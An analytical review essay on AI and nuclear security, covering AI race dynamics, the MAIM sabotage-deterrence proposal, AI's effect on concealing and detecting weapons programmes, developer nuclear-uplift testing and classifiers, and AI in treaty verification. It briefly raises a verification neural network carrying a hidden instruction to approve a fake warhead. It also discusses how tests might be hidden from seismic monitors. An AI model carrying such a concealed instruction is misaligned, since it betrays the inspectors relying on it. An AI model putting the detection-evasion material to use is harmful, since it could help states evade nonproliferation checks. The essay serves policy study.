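Leaders talk as if AI will be decisive. AI Frontiers cites the American National Security Strategy's claim that AI "will decide the future" and President Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in the field "will be the ruler of the world". Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In its latest five-year plan, China pledges "extraordinary measures" to achieve leadership in AI.

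Governments' actions are less consistent with that belief. The United States has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 AI chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it expected China's AI to threaten its survival. As of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues did not think China was obviously behaving as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that American actors had produced almost all of the narrative that China is in such a race. Public behaviour is imperfect evidence, because a serious state project might be secret. But it suggests that leaders think AI matters a great deal for wealth and power and do not yet think a rival's lead would cancel their nuclear deterrent.

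That could change quickly after a dramatic AI breakthrough. AI capabilities are also much harder to count than missiles. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles. AI Frontiers argues that these imaginary gaps contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### The temptation to attack first

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, unlike a strike meant to head off an attack that seems imminent. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for itself or to deny them to a rival. The second motive has a precedent in the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but never did so.

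Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would start a war over a rival's AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, also both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think war would become more plausible if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly. An AI race could also worsen a crisis over Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

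In a simple model, the temptation to attack a rival's project depends on three probabilities. Let d be the chance, in the leader's view, that the project will let the rival dominate everyone else, s the chance that an attack stops the project, and w the chance that an attack leads to nuclear war. If the leader considers domination and nuclear war equally bad, attacking looks worthwhile when d × s is greater than w. The table uses invented numbers, and its last two columns give d × s − w in percentage points.

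| Kind of attack | Stops the project (s) | Leads to nuclear war (w) | If d is 10% | If d is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a poorly protected project | 40% | 1% | +3 | +19 |
| Cyberattack on a well-protected project | 4% | 1% | −0.6 | +1 |
| Missile strike on data centres | 60% | 20% | −14 | +10 |

A leader who thinks domination is unlikely would be tempted only by an easy cyberattack. A leader who thinks the odds are about even would prefer a cyberattack as long as cyberattacks work, and a missile strike if they don't.

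### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose turning this temptation into a source of stability. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. They argue that any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so no state will try. They think the leading AI powers are already in this situation, because data centres are easy to find and hard to protect.

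The ladder of responses that Hendrycks and colleagues propose begins with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary. To keep the standoff from turning into war, they recommend that states explain their ladders to each other, improve their cyber weapons, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

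According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. Nuclear deterrence is less demanding, because a state can retaliate after a nuclear explosion without knowing much about its rival's laboratories. Under MAIM, a state has to act before the dangerous capability exists, and must judge from incomplete intelligence which training run warrants sabotage.

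Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves study but see a serious danger if AI projects become better protected. Once cyberattacks and other sabotage stop working, missiles are the only option left, as in the lower rows of the table. One government might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed the most advanced system was being trained there. Both sides also have to understand the rules in advance, or one may mistake sabotage for the start of a war. Sabotage only delays a project, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let states train powerful models without huge data centres. If stopping a project took one cyberattack a year for ten years, each with a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the total risk would be nearly 10%.

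Several critics would rather make attacks pointless. RAND has published a strategy called AGI Rideout, under which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win or slow the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also rejects threats of preventive war, in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both superpowers vulnerable.

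The disagreement is largely about whether leaders will come to believe that a decisive AI lead is likely. Better protection of AI projects rules out an easy cyberattack, which is the only tempting option for leaders who think such a lead is unlikely, but it pushes leaders who think it is likely towards missiles. Since leaders don't yet behave as if they expect to be disarmed, protection seems the safer choice for now, and it also makes it harder for terrorists or rivals to steal a model. Explaining what would count as a threatening project would help in either case.

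### Whether to race

A country may also respond to a rival's possible lead by racing to take the lead first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't in a country's own interest. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, and then revise them. They use numbers for the value of each outcome to one country, and intend only the order of the numbers to matter.

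| This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, as revised | 3 | 1 |

On the original numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the revision, a race between both countries has a lower value because it raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear war. Racing alone also has a lower value because victory may not bring domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But in the revised table, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races.

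Their case therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. On the revised numbers, holding back is better only if racing raises that chance by more than half, for instance from 30% to above 45%. That is plausible if, as they argue, no real race has begun and each side is watching the other for signs of one. It would be much less plausible if the rival had already committed to racing. They add that their case would be stronger if losing control of AI could mean human extinction, because even a rival's victory might then be better than a race.

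### Guarantees and the US–China dialogue

A country's promise to limit its use of AI could reduce a rival's incentive to build more weapons or attack early if the rival could check it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips with built-in processors that could prove what the chips had been doing or block forbidden uses. States could use these chips to guarantee limits on how far any country could get ahead, for example by capping the computing power used to train a model. Alternatively, a country could keep its lead but be barred from developing technology that undermines others' nuclear deterrents.

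The second promise directly addresses the fear that drives demand for nuclear weapons, and a leading country would much prefer it to the cap. But it is very hard to verify, because unforeseen inventions might threaten a deterrent and inspectors would have to monitor a country's whole research system. A country that was behind would probably want the cap, and want it while it could still bargain for one.

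Ordinary arms control faces similar problems. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, and that AI offers no equivalent measurements. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write that military and civilian AI are often the same, so checking compliance with a limit would expose military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to enforce standards that make military systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones.

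Talks between the two leading AI powers have not got that far. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* reported that Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Trump, Xi and Putin issued a four-point declaration in Shenzhen in November, but none of its points was about AI.

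An incident channel could help a government find out whether a failure in its data centres was an accident, the work of criminals or an attack by the other state. That would make mistaken retaliation less likely. It would do little to reassure a government that fears what its rival's AI will be able to do in five years, and nuclear forces take about that long or longer to build.

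## Whether AI helps secret weapons programmes more than inspectors

A government that wants nuclear weapons has to get them before anyone stops it. Iran's experience shows that discovery can lead to bombing. AI could help such a government hide its work, but it could also help inspectors and intelligence agencies detect that work. Montgomery points out in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that AI could speed up work on centrifuge parts and could also help identify likely production sites. The overall effect depends on which side improves faster.

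Secrecy matters more to some governments than to others. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) uses a classification by the political scientist Vipin Narang. A hedging state builds civilian nuclear technology that would shorten the path to a bomb, but puts off deciding whether to make one. A hiding state works on the weapon in secret, and a sprinting state races for it openly. A hedging state may start to hide if detection gets weaker, and a hiding state may sprint if it fears exposure.

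### Material and expertise

A state without highly enriched uranium or plutonium usually has to build plants to produce one of them, and these plants are large or give off emissions that sensors can detect. The final work on the weapon is much easier to hide because it can take place in small laboratories. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material, which is the hardest part to get and the most likely to reveal a programme. They still missed Iraq's large secret programme, which came to light only in 1991. The IAEA then gained wider inspection powers in countries that agreed to them.

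AI might help a state plan and run such a plant, but the plant would still need buildings, equipment and power. Montgomery makes a similar point about 3D printing. Printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as ordinary ones, and heat probably helped analysts find a secret North Korean enrichment site. Orders for the printers' special materials could also become a new warning sign.

A state that already has the material, as Iran may with its unaccounted-for uranium, faces a much lower barrier. It has largely finished producing the material, which is the most visible stage, so any help with the remaining steps matters more.

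The other barrier is expertise. Some of it is explicit knowledge, which people can write down, and language models are already good at finding and explaining published science, writing software and doing calculations. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't fully put into words, like how to ride a bicycle. Allison and Herzog, citing a 2025 chapter by Jeffrey Kaplow and Ryan Musto, think AI may soon replace some of the skilled staff a programme needs. Companies train general-purpose models on all of science for commercial reasons, so the models may become useful for weapons work without anyone intending it.

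It is much less clear how far a model can replace hands-on skill. It may be able to list what an experienced engineer would check when a machine fails, but somebody still has to do the checking and recognise a wrong answer. The states most able to build a bomb also tend to have the most expertise already. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced countries that know how to produce nuclear material and have chosen not to make weapons. AI would supply more of the missing expertise in poorer countries, but they also tend to lack the factories they would need.

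### A model of the race

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model to show what could happen if concealment and detection improve at different speeds. They offer it as an aid to reasoning, not a forecast. Concealment has a score P(t) and detection a score D(t), where t is the number of years after 2025. They call the gap between the scores, P(t) − D(t), the Relative Advantage Index, and a positive value means concealment is ahead. They set the starting scores at 20 for concealment and 50 for detection.

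Concealment follows an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly at first and flattens out near a ceiling of 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)).

The growth rate g is 0.23 a year for slow AI, 0.33 for medium and 1.19 for fast. Without the ceiling, the score would double about every 36, 25 and 7 months respectively. In the slow case, language models level off at roughly the ability of a capable graduate student. In the fast case, AI systems help build better successors.

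Detection improves in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. Allison and Herzog chose steps because governments have tended to upgrade detection after a crisis, as they did after the discovery of Iraq's programme. The chance that someone detects an attempt begun in year t is

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4(P − D))).

The 0.1 is the minimum chance of detection, so one attempt in ten is detected even with perfect concealment. The chance is 21% when the concealment score is 5 points higher than the detection score, 55% when the scores are equal, and 89% when the detection score is 5 points higher.

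States make an average of 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every 20 years. R(10) is the expected number of attempts that escape detection over ten years. The probability of at least one undetected attempt in that time is 1 − e^(−R(10)), so an R(10) of 0.40 means a 33% chance.

Allison and Herzog then test a large detection programme, which adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and makes detection more sensitive to the gap. This table gives their results for undetected attempts. It also gives the crossing times, when concealment overtakes detection, which follow from their formulas.

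| Pace of AI | Crossing, ordinary upgrades | Undetected attempts | Crossing, large programme | Undetected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 10.3 years | 0.00 |
| Medium | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 7.2 years | 0.13 |
| Fast | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 1.4 years | 0.39 |

The large programme therefore looks excellent against slow AI and nearly useless against fast AI.

### What drives the results

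The chance of detection changes so sharply around the crossing that it works almost like a switch. Before the crossing, nearly every attempt is caught, and soon afterwards about 90% escape. If t* is the crossing time in years, the total is therefore close to

0.05 × 0.9 × (10 − t*).

With ordinary upgrades, t* is 6.27 for slow AI, which gives 0.17, and 1.07 for fast AI, which gives 0.40. The large programme achieves little when AI is fast because it delays the crossing by only about four months. Concealment can gain 100 points in this model and the large programme adds only 32, so detection can't keep up for long once concealment grows quickly.

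The 0.00 for slow AI is partly due to the calculation stopping at the end of year 10. Detection then leads concealment by 82 points to about 80, but concealment overtakes it roughly four months later. Without further upgrades, undetected attempts would from then on build up at nearly the same rate as in the other cases.

The paper gives two versions of the detection formula with opposite signs. In equation 2, detection becomes more likely as concealment improves relative to detection methods, which makes no sense. Equation 2 would also make fast AI the safest case, with about 0.05 undetected attempts compared with about 0.3 for slow AI. The sign in equation 2 looks like a misprint, because equation 5, the version given above, reproduces the published results.

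Allison and Herzog also consider opportunism, in which more states try for a bomb because they expect to get away with it. The attempt rate can then rise to as much as four times its normal level when concealment is far ahead of detection. With fast AI, the expected number of undetected attempts rises from 0.40 to 1.44, which means a 76% chance of at least one. The large programme lowers the expected number to 0.90 and the chance to 59%. Almost all of this reduction comes from fewer states trying. A state that does try is hardly more likely to be caught, because concealment is still far enough ahead to keep the chance of detection close to its minimum.

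The opportunism figures don't quite match the printed formulas, which give about 1.34 instead of 1.44 for fast AI and 0.20 instead of 0.17 for slow AI. The differences are small, but the second decimal place means little.

Allison and Herzog want governments to invest heavily in detection early, perhaps through a joint effort with inspectors and technology companies. If AI advances very fast, they think better detection will no longer be enough. Governments would then get more from restricting AI, for instance with export controls on powerful models, or from giving states fewer reasons to want nuclear weapons.

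### Testing the assumptions

The second lesson depends heavily on the assumption that AI speeds up concealment continuously while detection improves only in steps. This assumption has some basis, because new inspection methods can wait years for approval and governments that value their sovereignty may resist them. But satellite companies and software firms improve their products between crises, and intelligence agencies can buy those products without an international agreement.

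If detection instead followed the same S-shaped curve as concealment, from its higher starting score, concealment would never overtake it, however fast AI advanced. The gap would still close, so some attempts would escape detection, but the total for fast AI would fall from 0.40 to about 0.13. Whether inspectors' tools can improve that quickly depends on how well they work in practice, which the section on verification covers.

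None of the scores is a measurement. If concealment started at 30 instead of 20, the total for slow AI would rise from 0.17 to about 0.27, slightly more than the published increase from slow to medium AI. The growth rates are taken from other things, such as the spread of 3D printing and the pace of progress in AI, but an AI model that doubles its performance on a set of tasks does not necessarily double a state's ability to hide an enrichment plant.

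There is a little more evidence for the attempt rate. If each of the ten advanced countries has a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme, the total is 0.05 attempts a year. Allison and Herzog count four secret efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Two of those began before 1991, which leaves two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. That count misses any programmes nobody found, and with only two cases the true rate could be anywhere from under 0.01 to about 0.2. Without opportunism, every total in the table would rise or fall in proportion to the attempt rate.

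The model accounts for physical limits on material only through its ceiling on concealment. Allison and Herzog set that ceiling at 120 and tried values from 100 to 140, all far above the highest score that detection reaches. If the need for large plants kept concealment below 50, concealment would not overtake detection at any speed of AI. The choice of ceiling therefore largely assumes an answer to whether AI can get around the material barrier.

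Detection today may be worse than the model implies. Allison and Herzog say they chose the slope of the detection curve to match inspectors' target of about 90%, but their formula makes detection almost certain with a 30-point lead. If one attempt in ten went undetected throughout the decade, the total would be 0.05 even in the best case.

Other simplifications make the danger look greater. The model sets an attempt's chance of escaping detection once, at the start, while a real programme may run for years. With a 10% chance of discovery each year, a five-year programme would have a 41% chance of being found. Undetected attempts also don't always produce a bomb, because many programmes fail for technical or political reasons.

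Allison and Herzog write that raising the detection floor from 10% to 15% would halve the total in the fast cases. By their own formula, it would lower the total by only about 6%, because the share of attempts that escape detection would fall from 90% to 85%. A higher floor would still help, but the smaller effect removes much of the reason for treating it as one of the best investments.

### Why earlier technologies disappointed

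Montgomery expects new technologies, including AI, to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. He notes that the number of states able to build the bomb has kept growing much faster than the number that have it. To help a weapons programme, a new technology has to reach it, work in local conditions and fit into everything else the programme is doing. Other states then react, for example with export controls or sabotage, which can also stop the technology from helping.

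His main example is the network run by A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco had already abandoned the design. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan took about six years to get its centrifuge working, compared with an average of two years for countries that had developed simpler designs themselves. Libya and Iran inherited many of the same problems.

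The network also made its customers easier to catch. They all needed similar parts, so intelligence agencies knew what to look for. By 2000 American and British agencies knew that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory to the ship that carried it. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation.

That conclusion goes a little too far. North Korea chose a better design and soon made the parts at home, which probably allowed it to build more weapons, although its first nuclear test used plutonium. It is also hard to know how far Iran would have got without Khan's help. But the case does show that giving someone the plans for a complicated machine does not by itself give them the ability to build it.

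Khan's customers did not know why the designers had made their choices, and a good enough language model might be able to reconstruct some of those reasons. Allison and Herzog argue that AI will spread more easily than earlier technologies because many countries already have people who use it every day. They compare these users to Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists, who became the core of its military drone operations. AI would help less with the physical work, since a programme would still have to buy or make its parts and run a plant that others might find.

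AI might also mislead the people who rely on it. In biology tests described in a September 2026 system card, a report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew the field were more likely to catch these errors. If nuclear engineering is similar, AI would help beginners less than experienced teams, which need less help.

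### What AI developers test

AI developers try to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from AI compared with ordinary tools. This is hard to do for nuclear weapons because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic therefore began working in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that manages nuclear weapons. The agency's staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude models in a secure environment.

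They then helped to build a classifier that flags worrying conversations. It is meant to tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The agency supplied a list of warning signs that it could share without revealing classified details. The company wrote artificial conversations to test the classifier, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

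The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful examples and flagged none of the harmless ones, an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful. In real use almost none are, so most flags could still be false, as with missile warnings. Anthropic found that the classifier did flag harmless discussions of Middle East news, and that a second check, which looked at several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's testing team who did not know it was running. All of these results come from Anthropic itself, and they measure how well the classifier spots suspicious questions without showing how much the answers would have helped.

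To test the answers more directly, OpenAI asked nine specialists in nuclear and radiological subjects to probe a version of its 2024 model o1 that had no safety training. It also gave its models 222 multiple-choice questions on topics such as reactor physics and the theft of nuclear material, and the released o1 beat the older GPT-4o by 20%. This is evidence that o1 knows more about these topics, but running a plant takes much more than choosing the right answer from a list.

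Nuclear results have become less prominent since then. Anthropic once had a single danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 still grouped the four together. The summary of findings in the September card includes weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. The table of contents in OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 lists capability assessments for biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but none for nuclear weapons. Developers may think the material barrier makes nuclear misuse less urgent. Some testing may also be secret. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that in October 2024 President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

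The September card does include one threshold relevant to the fast scenario, for AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that include weapons development. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it, because the model had not doubled the pace of the company's own AI progress and was not close to replacing its senior researchers. That evidence comes from AI research, so it provides little direct evidence about nuclear engineering.

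Safeguards on a commercial AI service are most useful against individuals and small groups, who are also the least likely to be able to produce nuclear material. A government can download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run, and use it on its own computers. The developer would then have no conversations to monitor, and other states would again have to look for the weapons programme's facilities and purchases.

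## What AI can do for treaty verification

Checking compliance with a treaty or searching for a secret programme largely means sorting through data. Inspectors and analysts collect far more camera footage, seismic records and satellite images than they can study, and nearly all of it shows nothing wrong. AI can save them a lot of time by setting most of it aside, but it is hard to find out how often it also sets aside something important.

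### Surveillance footage

Nuclear inspectors already use AI to review camera footage. In 2021, the IAEA maintained more than 1,300 cameras at nuclear facilities. They run around the clock, and the IAEA says AI has made reviewing the footage more efficient. Euratom, which carries out the European Union's own safeguards inspections, is introducing a tool that inspectors train to pick out periods when something relevant may have happened.

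The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool cut the events for manual review from 700 to 11 in a six-month period. The Centre, the European Commission's science service, built the tool and says it still spots everything that matters. But the Centre gives no miss rate for the tool or for a tired person reviewing all 700 events.

A low miss rate is hard to prove. If a tool catches all of n test events, we can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 3 in n. After 100 successes with no misses, the true miss rate could therefore still be as high as 3%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Real diversions are so rare that tests have to use ordinary movements of equipment or staged thefts, and a real thief would try to avoid resembling either.

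Inspectors can also check a random sample of what the tool discards. If they looked at 50 of the 689 discarded events, they would have a 92% chance of exposing a tool that was wrong about one discarded event in twenty, so sampling is a good protection against bad software. If the tool had missed only one event, they would have a 7% chance of finding it, so sampling offers little protection against a single well-disguised theft.

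### Explosions and earthquakes

The network that monitors nuclear testing also uses AI. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, runs this network although the treaty is not in force. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the 321 planned stations had been certified by the end of 2025. Most detect waves in the ground, the oceans or the air, and the others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

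Ali and Alamneh count about 1.02 million events in one of the network's bulletins for 2000 to 2024, or roughly 112 a day. The only known nuclear tests in those years were North Korea's six, about one for every 170,000 events.

Software groups the signals from different stations into events before analysts look at them, but it sometimes joins unrelated signals or misses real events. A newer program, NET-VISA, looks for the set of events that best explains all the signals. It takes into account how often events occur in each region, how waves travel and how reliably each station detects them. In an early test, its developers found that it missed about 60% fewer events than the existing software.

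The gain in operation was smaller. The CTBTO has run NET-VISA alongside the older software since January 2018. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, 2023) reports that it added about 4.6% to the events in the final bulletin. Analysts had probably already been finding by hand many of the events that the older software missed.

In 2025, a CTBTO working group approved NET-VISA as the starting point for the analysts' work, 16 years after its developers began work on it. That fits the assumption in Allison and Herzog's race model that detection improves in occasional steps. Some delay is justified, though, because a treaty body that wrongly announced a nuclear test would lose much of its credibility.

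Deciding whether an event was an explosion is a separate task. The Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy?* describes a statistical method based on how rock deforms at the source, which differs between explosions and earthquakes. The method was 99% accurate on a dataset of known American tests, compared with 82% for earlier methods, according to SciTechDaily. If it misclassified 1% of natural events as explosions, the network would still get about 400 false alarms a year.

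Results from one region may also not hold in another, so a government that wanted to hide a test could choose a region missing from a model's training data. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) tested a neural network, trained mostly on events in the Pacific Northwest, on recordings from elsewhere. The network often mistook surface events, such as landslides, for explosions. Retraining it with 1,866 more recordings of surface events and 2,502 of nearby explosions improved its results on surface events, but it still performed poorly on the explosions. A second model performed better. *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation* (2026) calls such mismatches between training data and new data the norm in seismology and recommends testing every model on regions missing from its training data.

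An earthquake can also mask the seismic signal of a small explosion. The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025) describes an experiment by Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They scaled down recordings of real explosions in Nevada and added them to earthquake records. Their detector found a 1.7-ton explosion 97% of the time when no earthquake interfered, but only 37% of the time when an earthquake struck within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometres of the explosion.

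*Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes* (Carmichael, 2025) presents this as a test of the US National Research Council's 2012 finding that earthquakes can't effectively hide explosions. But 1.7 tons is tiny even compared with the tests of hundreds of tons that the United States accuses China of preparing. Carmichael thinks an earthquake is unlikely to hide a nuclear test completely, because analysts also look for other evidence, such as radioactive gases.

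Even a confident classification could still be disputed. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* quotes the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, as saying that final confirmation must come from what inspectors find on the ground. Inspectors can only practise until the treaty is in force, and a six-week exercise is scheduled in Namibia for October and November 2026.

### Searching satellite pictures

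Satellites are used to monitor known nuclear sites, while automatic searches for unknown ones are still experimental. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) reports that the IAEA compares radar images of nuclear facilities from different dates. Radar works at night and through cloud, and two passes over the same place can reveal vehicle tracks or slight ground movement. The paper also shows an algorithm that counts and classifies aircraft at a Russian air base, but gives no error rates. According to Allison and Herzog, AI tools that use heat images have shown early promise in finding nuclear sites, but states make this difficult by disguising the sites.

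Suppose a classifier searches 100,000 industrial sites, 10 of which belong to secret weapons programmes. It detects 95% of the real sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average it finds 9.5 real sites and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. If its errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that it misses at least one real site.

Analysts then have to check each alarm using sharper images and shipping records. At two hours each, 1,000 alarms would take one analyst a little over a year. Suppose the analysts reject 98% of the false alarms but also mistakenly reject 5% of the real sites. The table shows which alarms remain, and how the results change if the classifier has a lower threshold and detects 99% of real sites but flags 5% of the others.

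| Stage | Real sites on the list | False alarms on the list | Chance of having lost at least one real site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 9.5 | 1,000 | 40% |
| The same, after analysts' review | 9.0 | 20 | 64% |
| Lower threshold | 9.9 | 5,000 | 10% |
| The same, after analysts' review | 9.4 | 100 | 46% |

With the original classifier, about 29 sites remain after the review, and more pictures may not settle any of them. Somebody has to visit, or an intelligence agency has to find other evidence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that international inspectors receive tips from national agencies and then investigate suspect sites, but that this is politically much easier in countries that have accepted wider inspection powers. Twenty fruitless factory visits could use up a lot of goodwill. The burden would fall after the first search, because analysts could keep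 a list of harmless sites and concentrate on new or altered ones.

A missed site matters less if the same government owns other sites, since finding any one of them would be enough to expose it. A government that owned all ten would almost certainly be caught, while one with a single site would escape detection about 10% of the time.

### Inspections by satellite

Morić and Korda's main proposal is to replace visits by inspectors with what they call cooperative technical means. Each side would deliberately put its weapons in view of the other's satellites, whereas under older agreements each side promised not to interfere with those satellites. The Federation of American Scientists published the proposal three months before New START expired.

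The inspecting state would choose a time and a silo or submarine, and the host would open the hatch as a satellite passed overhead. To show how many warheads a missile carried, the host would remove its nose cone. Bombers would have codes painted on top. An AI program would count the aircraft in satellite radar images, which can be taken in any weather, and a sharper camera would photograph the codes when the sky cleared. At warhead stores, the host might lay chains or compacted sand across the roads so that radar could show whether a lorry had passed.

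Some verification tasks need sharper pictures than companies now sell. Morić and Korda could not tell from good commercial satellite images, which have a resolution of 30 centimetres, whether some open submarine tubes held missiles or only water seals. A secret American picture that President Trump published in 2019 was about three times sharper.

Remote checks would disturb a base less than a visit, so there could be more of them. If a country hid extra warheads on 25 of its 500 missiles, as in the earlier example, ten counts a year would have a 40% chance of catching it, and forty would have an 87% chance.

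The scheme has gaps. A satellite can't tell a warhead from a decoy of the same shape, so a count gives only an upper limit. A few warheads might also leave a store unnoticed. Orbits are predictable, so a host could load a missile into its silo unseen if the time between satellite passes were long enough. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that loading a large Russian missile takes about 12 hours.

They write that satellites could provide the same transparency as New START's inspections if everyone cooperated, but that the chance of catching a cheat would be lower at first. The second claim is more convincing. There is a precedent for limiting weapons without on-site inspections, since the United States and the Soviet Union observed the limits of the unratified SALT II agreement that way until 1986.

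### Proving that a warhead is a warhead

A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would need a way to show that the objects entering the dismantling plant were real warheads. Simple radiation checks have worked before. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried a different arrangement of warheads. But a measurement detailed enough to prove that an object is a warhead may also reveal its design.

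One remedy is an information barrier, a computer that takes the measurement and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host then has to trust that the computer doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector has to trust that the host hasn't rigged it.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge protocol, which would let an inspector check that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. Suppose that neutrons sent through a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to a particular detector. The host secretly loads that detector with 700 counts beforehand, and loads every other detector so that a genuine warhead would bring it to 1,000 as well. If the object is genuine, every detector ends at 1,000, so the totals reveal nothing about the design. If it is a fake that adds 350 counts instead of 300, that detector ends at 1,050.

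A dishonest host could load the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. The inspector therefore tests the object alongside a reference warhead, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile, and decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object. A cheating host goes undetected half the time in one round, but only 3% of the time in five. Researchers have tried this kind of comparison on blocks of metal, but no treaty has used it.

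AI might recognise a warhead from a complicated radiation pattern, but a simple device that both sides can take apart is better for this job because AI could make the problem of trust worse. A neural network trained on real warheads may hold secret information about them in its internal settings, and the inspector could not easily rule out a hidden instruction to approve a fake. Fujimoto and Benz say that methods for understanding how neural networks work internally can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

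### Consent and sensors

The main objection to expecting much from AI in treaty verification is that arms control already has fairly good sensors but too few willing governments.

1. Verification reduces danger mainly by making agreed limits credible.
2. No agreed limit exists without the consent of the states it binds.
3. States have recently refused or withdrawn consent for reasons that had little to do with the quality of monitoring.
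4. AI improves monitoring but leaves those reasons as they are.
5. AI therefore can't do much for arms control at present.

The claim about recent refusals has strong support. Russia shut out American inspectors over the war in Ukraine, and a successor to New START is stalled over whether China, Britain and France should join. The test ban has 187 signatories and a nearly complete monitoring network, but after 30 years it lacks the ratifications it needs. Monitoring has sometimes mattered, though, and doubts about detecting small tests were among the reasons senators gave for rejecting the test ban in 1999.

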